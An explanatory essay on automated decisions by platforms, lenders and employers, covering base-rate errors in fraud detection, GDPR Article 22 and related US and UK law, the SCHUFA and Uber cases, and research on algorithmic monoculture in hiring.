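# Automated decisions by powerful platforms and the case for giving people alternatives

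## Automated decisions and where people meet them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. For example, a marketplace freezes a seller's account, a lender turns down a loan, or a delivery app stops sending orders to a courier, quite possibly without anyone at the company reviewing the case first. Organisations automate these decisions because there are so many of them and software makes them quickly and cheaply, but it gets some of them wrong. Since the 1970s, lawmakers and scholars have argued over whether the people affected should have some alternative to accepting the result.

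Platforms make many of these automated decisions. A platform is a company that runs, and sets the rules for, an online service through which many people work, trade, speak or get information. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies also make automated decisions, using much the same systems.

### From data to action

A company looking for fraudulent accounts, for example, starts with data about each account, such as its age, the device behind it, its payment history and how many messages it sends in an hour. Software turns this data into a score, a number meant to estimate how likely the account is to be fraudulent. Using data to predict or evaluate a person's behaviour, interests or reliability like this is called profiling. If the score is above a threshold the company has set in advance, the system suspends the account, holds a payment or asks for proof of identity.

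The score can come from a formula that somebody wrote down, but today it more often comes from machine learning. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that designers choose which facts the system will see and which categories it will sort people into, such as "safe" and "risky" borrowers. A learning algorithm then works out the rule that connects the facts to the categories, using a large number of past cases that are already correctly labelled. The resulting score may look like a probability, but it need not be one.

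People still make most of the important choices, but they make them earlier and for everyone at once. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes an employer who wants software to pick out good employees and must first decide what "good" means. If it means "rarely late", the system will mark down people who live far from work, who may well be poorer, whatever their other merits. A system built from past decisions can also repeat their bias. In the 1980s, a British medical school based an admissions program on its earlier decisions, and the program went on rejecting women and people with an immigrant background just as the human selectors had.

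Choosing the threshold means trading off two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, such as an honest user marked as a fraudster, and a false negative is a fraudster it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. A better score makes this trade-off less severe, but for a given score, no change to the threshold reduces both errors. Which error is worse depends on the use. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that with a spam filter, deleting a real email may do more harm than letting an unwanted one through. With account fraud, the company sets the threshold and bears much of the harm from a missed fraudster, but the honest user bears most of the harm from a wrongful suspension.

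Error rates from testing are also less reliable when the people assessed later differ from those in the test. A pregnancy test that works on teenagers may do worse on middle-aged women. In fraud detection, this mismatch can also arise because fraudsters change their behaviour to escape detection.

### Where people meet them

The best public count of automated decisions covers online speech and trade, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives users rights against online platforms, requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.80 billion statements from the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about nine million a day. Far fewer involve people losing posts or accounts, though, because one service,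 Google Shopping, files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings, as Maynard found in *DSA statements of reasons*. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms were enforcing their own terms rather than legislation in 99% of the decisions they took in the first half of 2025.

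Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained. Meta is also automating later stages of the process. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and that the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than its human reviewers. That may be true, but some errors can still be serious. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of a national day of action. It first attributed the suspension to unusually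 heavy posting, but said a day later that its automated protections had reacted wrongly to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts.

Delivery and ride apps use software to manage work from start to finish. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes apps in the United States that assign jobs, set pay, monitor performance and deactivate workers (close their accounts) without warning. Uber (2025) alone counted 9.4 million drivers and couriers, and in surveys collected by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, platform work accounts for 2–5% of EU employment. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work that makes automation part of the legal definition of a labour platform. Article 1 describes a platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated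 decision-making systems (*Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the apps cut off the wrong people. In the survey behind the Human Rights Watch report, 40 of 127 workers had lost access to a platform at some point, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. That is worrying, but the sample is too small to yield a rate. It can also be hard to find out whether software was responsible. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a driver near Chicago who lost about three months of work because Uber mistook her temporary licence for a fake. She recalls support staff telling her that an AI system had flagged the document, but Uber told the reporters that a person had made the mistake and that humans do all its fraud reviews.

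The DSA's reporting duty does not cover employers, lenders or insurers, so the evidence from those fields consists mostly of individual cases. In hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. As alleged, the score compared with the threshold was simply the applicant's age. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, and the company settled it in 2023 for $365,000, according to Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026). Most rejected applicants never learn this much about how they were rejected. They usually cannot tell whether anyone read their application, and the employer or its supplier keeps the records that would show it.

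Credit scoring has worked this way for a long time. By 2018, Scantamburlo and colleagues could cite Experian, a credit reference agency that used machine learning to approve or deny mortgage applications, and online lenders that considered an applicant's career and education. Often a bank employee makes the decision with advice from the software. The next section discusses when that employee's part is large enough to matter in law.

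Insurers use similar tools to score claims for signs of fraud, and health insurers use them to help decide what treatment to cover. American states have started to regulate their use in coverage decisions. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, lists a 2025 Texas law that forbids the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits and a 2026 Washington State law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny them. Public agencies can also use software to judge eligibility for pensions, housing assistance or unemployment benefits, sometimes with disastrous results, which are discussed later.

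The most common automated decision is what to show someone who opens a feed, though it hardly feels like a decision. Each time, software called a recommender system selects and orders the posts, videos or products the person sees. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, which no human staff could rank for each reader. Any single ranking does little harm, but a shop or a journalist whose posts rank slightly lower in everyone's feed can lose an audience without ever receiving a notice.

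### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly honest people

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are made up, but they describe a good detector. Here is what it does:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47,500 | 99,500 | 147,000 |
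| Not flagged | 2,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,853,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 147,000 accounts it flags, 99,500 belong to honest people. If the platform suspends every flagged account, about 68% of the suspensions are mistakes.

The reason is that fraud is rare. For every fraudulent account on this platform there are 199 honest ones, and 1% of 199 is about two. So the detector picks up roughly two honest users for each fraudster it catches. In general, if a share $p$ of accounts is fraudulent, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

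$$\text{honest share of flagged accounts} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pd}$$

When $p$ is small, the honest users dominate unless $f$ is much smaller still.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A company could truthfully advertise the detector as 99% accurate because it classifies 99% of the accounts correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would classify 99.5% correctly.

The flag is still useful. An account picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, while a flagged one has a 32% chance. A flagged account is well worth investigating, but the flag is a poor reason to close it. A platform that responds to a flag by requesting identification therefore does far less damage than one that responds with a permanent ban.

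The platform could also raise its threshold. Suppose the stricter setting wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts and catches 70% of fraudulent ones. Honest people then make up 22% of the flagged accounts (9,950 of 44,950), but the number of fraudsters missed rises from 2,500 to 15,000. The honest share would also be lower if fraud were more common. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts were about 5% of Facebook's worldwide daily active users in the last quarter of 2025. If the fraud rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, only 17% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would be honest. The 68% figure therefore illustrates how a detector that sounds excellent can flag mostly honest people when an offence is rare, but it isn't a forecast for any real platform.

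Companies publish error rates both as a share of all content and as a share of the actions they take against it. Meta says that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram. If people produced 200 billion pieces of content, 0.1% would be 200 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. If Meta uses "precision" as statisticians do, roughly one in eleven of its enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. This measure is more useful to someone whose post has already been removed than the first, which gives the chance that any given post will be wrongly removed.

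### Three alternatives and an old legal idea

An honest person in the wrong cell of that table could ask for human review, a way to contest the decision, or a way to opt out. In human review, a person who has the power to change the machine's decision examines it. In October 2026, Meta promised Brazil's electoral court such a review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Contesting means showing that the decision is wrong and getting it changed, which usually requires notice, reasons and access to evidence. Opting out means choosing not to be subject to the automated decision, or to the profiling behind it, while keeping the service.

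The new labour convention combines two of these. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), workers may request a written explanation of a significant automated decision against them, such as a suspension, and a review with appropriate human involvement.

The idea of legally limiting automated decisions is nearly fifty years old. France's data protection law of January 1978 forbade courts to base any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public agencies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when others used the results against them.

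Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to all member states. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example on their performance at work or creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, generally if there were safeguards such as a chance for people to put their point of view.

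The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and most of the later argument is about its Article 22. The article keeps the right, mentions profiling by name and adds a third exception, for people who give explicit consent. Where a company relies on consent or on a contract, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In all three laws, the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that puts an employee somewhere in the chain can try to argue that the right does not apply.

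## When a decision counts as automated

Most of the rights that lawmakers have created against automated decisions depend on how the law defines "automated". Suppose a bank refuses two loan applicants, Anna and Ben, because of the same low credit score. Software refuses Anna by itself, while an employee looks at Ben's score for a few seconds and clicks "refuse". Under the GDPR, Anna has the right to human intervention, to contest the refusal, and to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the employee's click counts as human involvement, Ben has none of these rights under Article 22, though he can still see and correct the data the bank holds about him. One exception is the DSA's right to complain about a platform's restrictions, which applies whether software or a person imposed them.

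### The European test

Article 22 covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects the person "similarly significantly". A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In guidelines adopted in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators added other factors, including how strongly the decision affects the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them.

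Under the regulators' guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without influencing it doesn't count. The regulators therefore rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude any case a human had touched. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the rulings described below go in much the same direction.

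A company may not make a decision that meets both conditions unless one of three exceptions applies. The first is that national or EU law authorises the decision, as some laws do for detecting fraud and tax evasion. The second is that the person explicitly consents, but consent must be free, which it hardly is when a worker would lose the job by refusing. The third is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Platforms have a contract with every user and every worker, so how far this exception covers them depends largely on what counts as necessary. In 2018 the regulators read the word narrowly and said full automation isn't necessary if a company could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist.

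### A score that is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In one case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, based on information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights of the different factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because it only passed information to lenders, who decided.

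If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no way to get the score explained, because only the agency knew how it worked, and the agency said the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

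After SCHUFA, whether a decision counts as automated depends less on whether a person was present than on how far the score determined the outcome. Even if a conscientious clerk handles the application, the score can be the decision if a low one practically always leads to refusal. But the Court did not define how "strongly" a lender must rely on the score, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a lender that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores. The same score can also be an automated decision at one bank and background information at another, and the agency that produces it may not know which. The case involved two separate companies, and its reasoning could plausibly extend to a single company that scores people in one department and decides about them in another, but the Court did not have to settle that.

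### The British and American tests

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU regulators had already set out roughly the same test, but in guidelines rather than statute. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

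EU law allows a company to automate a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. The British Act generally removes this requirement, as long as the company informs the person and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. It keeps the older kind of ban only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Covered consumers' rights include opting out.

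An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that served as a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. If a loan officer relies heavily on a score but also reads the file, the decision is therefore probably outside the rules, while in the EU the score itself might count as a decision under SCHUFA. California also uses a closed list of subjects instead of "similarly significant" effects: financial services, housing, education, work and pay, and healthcare. The list makes it easier to tell in advance which decisions the rules cover, but the rules will usually not help someone suspended by a social network or marketplace, however much money they lose.

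Colorado has moved further away from "solely". Its 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed before it took effect, covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Output that merely assisted a person could qualify if it was capable of altering the outcome. The state then passed a new law, SB 26-189. According to Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker entry, *Consumer rights in Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, the bill reached the state senate on 1 May 2026, the governor signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives consumers rights to request their personal data and to have factual errors in it corrected. Its title refers to the use of such technology "in consequential decisions", a phrase that would also fit a decision a person makes with software's help. Businesses can't easily escape a test that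 broad by adding a reviewer, but it also gives them duties over many decisions that a person really did make.

### Uber's suspended drivers

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 French drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

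The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for fraud, for instance for seeming to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare or to accept trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, a permanent one. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. It considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account could no longer earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, wrote in its summary of the case, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000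 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. On this last point Uber and the authority disagree about the facts, so the court hearing the appeal will presumably have to examine how the system worked.

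Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers lost their accounts. It told Sterling that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is weak evidence of the scale of the whole practice. It has some bearing on whether the fine is fair, but the authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, as the GDPR's penalty rules encourage, and a fine calculated that way will look enormous next to any count of drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

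Several drivers, most of them British, went to court in the Netherlands after Uber deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had been involved in those decisions. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the decisions as automated, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic. The same day, ruling on drivers' requests for data from Uber and a rival ride app, Ola, it also treated several of the companies' routine processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and producing "fraud probability scores".

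The appeal court's 2023 ruling discounted nominal human involvement and applied Article 22 to the ordinary running of the app as well as to the loss of an account. The regulator's later fine depends on the simpler finding that nobody was involved at all. If Uber proves on appeal that employees took part in permanent deactivations, the 2023 ruling suggests that Uber will also have to show that they influenced the decisions.

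### Four hard cases

If a clerk at a lender approves every output of the software, EU regulators, the British Act and California's rules would all treat her decisions as automated if her approval is a formality, but that is hard to prove. Suppose the software is right 99.9% of the time and the clerk has approved 200 outputs in a row. A careful clerk would do the same about 82% of the time, because there would usually be nothing to correct, so the streak is very weak evidence that she isn't checking. A streak of 5,000 is strong evidence, since a careful clerk would have had less than a 1% chance of finding no errors. If the software is less accurate, a much shorter streak is suspicious. An investigator would also want to know how long she spends on each file and whether she sees anything besides the score, but the lender holds those records.

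Suppose that software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top ten applications. A person decides about those ten, but nobody at the employer has looked at the other 490, so the software seems to have rejected them. The employer could reply that it made only one decision, whom to hire, and that a person made it. SCHUFA makes this reply weak, because a rank below ten led to rejection every time. The employer may still have acted lawfully. It could argue that automation was necessary to handle so many applications, as in the regulators' shortlist example, although 500 is far fewer than the tens of thousands in that example. If the argument succeeded, the 490 would still be entitled to ask for human intervention.

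When software suspends an account until a person reviews it, the decision could be either the suspension or the final outcome. If only the final outcome counts, a company could leave an account frozen for weeks without ever making an automated decision. If the suspension counts, its seriousness depends partly on how long the account waits for review, which nobody knows when the software acts. Even a short suspension can do real damage at the wrong moment, as when No Kings lost 90 minutes on its day of protest. The Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary suspensions as decisions in their own right because drivers lost income during them. This seems the better reading, since otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by reviewing cases slowly.

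Ranking a feed is clearly automated, but it is very doubtful whether each ranking has a significant effect. Showing one post slightly lower in one person's feed hardly affects its author. Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising also has no significant effect, but an advertisement can have one if, for example, it exploits a vulnerability that the advertiser knows about. But if assigning rides is a significant decision because a driver's income depends on it, a self-employed video maker whose posts stop appearing can make a similar argument. She would have trouble proving it, because she gets no notice and her loss comes from millions of small rankings. A shop that is a registered company can't make the argument, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. California's list of significant decisions doesn't include feeds.

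### What a token reviewer saves

In the earlier example, the platform's detector flags 147,000 accounts, most of them honest. If an employee spends 20 seconds on each before clicking "suspend", the reviews take about 820 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people. Investigating each account properly for ten minutes would take 24,500 hours, or a month's work for about 150 people. These times are made up, but the gap between them is realistic enough. If a court accepts any human involvement as sufficient, both kinds of review put the suspensions outside Article 22, and the quick one takes a thirtieth of the staff time.

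The 20-second human review doesn't help the honest user and can leave them with fewer rights than a fully automated decision would. If the software had acted alone, the platform would have needed one of the three exceptions, and would usually have had to offer a human who could change the result. With the review, the platform can answer that a human has already decided. A strict "solely" test therefore rewards companies for adding the least expensive human review they can.

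Requiring "meaningful" involvement should remove the reward, but only if someone can check what the employee did, which users generally can't. A regulator can demand the records, but that takes time. Six years passed between the French drivers' complaint and the fine. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, avoids part of the problem because its rules on automated decision-making cover systems that "take or support" significant decisions about workers. A company can't escape those rules just by adding a reviewer. But the directive protects only people who work through platforms, so borrowers, tenants and ordinary users still depend on Article 22.

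### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would replace people's right "not to be subject" to significant automated decisions with a rule allowing companies to make such decisions where one of the three exceptions applied. The contract exception would also apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

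Replacing the right with a permission might have changed little by itself, because the exceptions stayed the same, but companies could have argued that Article 22 was no longer a prohibition. The new contract wording would probably have mattered more. Critics could no longer have called an automated suspension unnecessary just because an employee could have made the decision. This would have removed one of the main obstacles to full automation for a platform that has a contract with everyone it suspends. People could still have asked for human intervention afterwards and contested the result.

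The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the changes to Article 22's structure from an early draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March. In April, the country chairing the talks explained in a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), that several governments wanted to keep a prohibition with limited exemptions. The note put the point about contracts into a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding. The Council kept this arrangement in its draft of 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026).

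Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this outcome. He considers the clarification about contracts the most useful part of the Commission's change to the article, and objects that the Council's draft also leaves the EDPB to specify criteria for decisions based on profiling. He is partly right, since a regulator that reads "necessary" narrowly could give the recital little weight. But a court could rely on the recital to read the word more broadly, which would give platforms some of what the Commission had offered them.

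The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is due to settle its own in February 2027, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the member states will then negotiate a final text with the Commission. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

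## The argument that people are owed an alternative

The people who wrote Article 22 and similar laws assumed that anyone facing a serious automated decision should be able to do something about it. Whether companies and agencies really owe people that is a moral question. The usual argument that they do has five steps:

1. Some automated decisions seriously affect a person's income, speech or access to services.
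2. The person often cannot avoid the decider or go elsewhere.
3. The decider makes errors whose cost falls mostly on others.
4. Power of this kind should be answerable to the people under it.
5. So those people are owed a way to challenge the decision or to escape it.

The first three steps are factual claims that may be true of some platforms but not others. The fourth is a moral claim, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The conclusion leaves open whether the alternative has to involve a human, a question the next section discusses.

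### How much a person can lose

Nearly everyone would agree that losing three months' work, as the Uber driver near Chicago did, is serious. But a sceptic could say that the platform only took back something it had given her. On this view, a marketplace that closes a seller's account leaves her where she was before she joined.

That might be true of an account opened last week, but not of a seller who, since opening hers, has left another job, bought stock and collected 500 good reviews that she can't take with her. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives such reliance as one reason for imposing duties on private companies that automate decisions about jobs, credit and housing. This reason doesn't cover someone who applies for a first job or loan and has nothing to lose yet. For her, the premise has to depend on how much people need jobs and loans. They need them a great deal, but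 one refusal matters much less if she can apply somewhere else.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation treats people badly, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Anyone who trusts competition to discipline companies is relying mainly on exit. A platform that suspends honest sellers loses their fees to its rivals, so it should have an incentive to make fewer mistakes, even if no law requires it to.

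Competition probably prevents some mistakes, but it is poor at preventing wrongful suspensions. The detector in the earlier example flagged 99,500 honest users, only 1% of the platform's honest users. The stricter threshold would have spared most of them but missed 12,500 more fraudsters, each of whom could cheat many customers. A company might reasonably decide that losing the 1% is cheaper, and a competitor with similar costs would decide the same. The other 99% never see the suspensions, so they have no reason to leave.

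Hirschman noticed two further problems with exit. If all the firms in a market share a fault, they may just exchange unhappy customers, and none loses enough revenue to be pushed to fix it. And the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

Some people also lose far more than others by leaving. A driver in a city with three ride apps can switch fairly easily, so the second premise may be false for her. But a video maker who leaves a platform usually loses her followers.

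Companies can also reply that users accepted the terms, including the rules on suspension. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, discusses the same reply as it applies to data collection. She points out that most people don't read the terms, and that giving up a smartphone to protect one's data can mean losing touch with one's community. A better version of the reply doesn't depend on users reading the terms. Honest users want fraudsters gone, so they would probably agree to a rule that lets the platform suspend accounts on suspicion. But a user who didn't know whether she would be one of the 99,500 would also want a way back, at least if it was cheap to provide. This kind of consent therefore justifies suspending accounts quickly, but not making the suspensions final.

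### When rivals use the same model

Even when people can choose among many companies, those companies may all make the same decision. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same or similar models, so the same people are refused everywhere.

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied its effect on employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires on average than if they had both used their own judgement. This is because two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice.

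The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an employer with a silly hiring rule doesn't normally wrong the people it rejects, since they can try the next employer. But if most of an industry applies the same rule, those people lose a large part of their opportunities, and somebody ought to justify that.

Suppose that ten lenders each refuse 20% of applicants, and that someone applies to all ten. If the lenders decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If they share one model, it is one in five. The number of different models matters here, not the number of lenders:

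| Independent models among the ten lenders | Applicants refused by all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

In every row, the average applicant gets two refusals out of ten. A regulator that examined each lender separately would see no difference between the first row and the last.

Real lenders are never fully independent, because they look at the same incomes and missed payments, and all of them should refuse someone who can't repay a loan. Independence also helps borrowers who won't repay. If each lender spots 80% of these borrowers, one who tries ten independent lenders has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that misses the problem. So a shared model's refusal of the same people everywhere is an objection to it only if the model is wrong about some of them.

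### What researchers have measured

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of how much the failures of different systems overlap. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the paper's experiments, training models on the same data reliably increased the overlap, but building them from the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects.

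Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of voice recordings, three products got 22%, 26% and 47% of the items wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the items, but they all failed on 12.9%. Later improvements didn't help much with these items. When one product improved, on average only 10% of the gains were on items that its competitors all got wrong, though such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. The tests used recordings, images and text, however, and no one was refused anything as a result.

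The best evidence about real people comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and software scored how they played. On average it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and the employers were unlikely to consider the rest. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten.

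If every position had turned away 42% of its applicants independently, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but the researchers also found more total rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's own rejection rate. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could count against her at every employer she tried during that time.

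For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere no more often than chance would predict. This suggests, but does not establish, that the shared vendor caused the overlap at pymetrics.

The economists designed their applications to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in quality, so even employers with no connection to each other have a reason to reject the same people.

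In principle, rejected applicants could also have been recommended for other positions. When the researchers had 495 of the company's models assess 939 applicants, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant doesn't know which positions use a model that would recommend her. The researchers estimated that she would need to apply for 25 positions to bring her risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

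Employers now also use large language models to screen applicants. Competing companies make these models, but the models' judgments still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 20 models to rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, since all the firms in a simulated market were filling the same one. But on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known, more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes. Better models may therefore leave applicants with less real choice between employers.

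Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten newer models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival, which would happen to about 1% of candidates if each model's preference were a coin flip. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates when trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns such models into assistants.

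Part of this increase is desirable, because the finished models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills and experience fitted the job, and so agreed more often about who was better. But that can't explain why the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, because the researchers gave both groups the same qualifications and changed only details such as the graduation date. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the largest commercial models might behave differently.

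### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about exclusion. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one employer will also not necessarily be rejected by all, because the runner-up at the first may be the best candidate left for the second.

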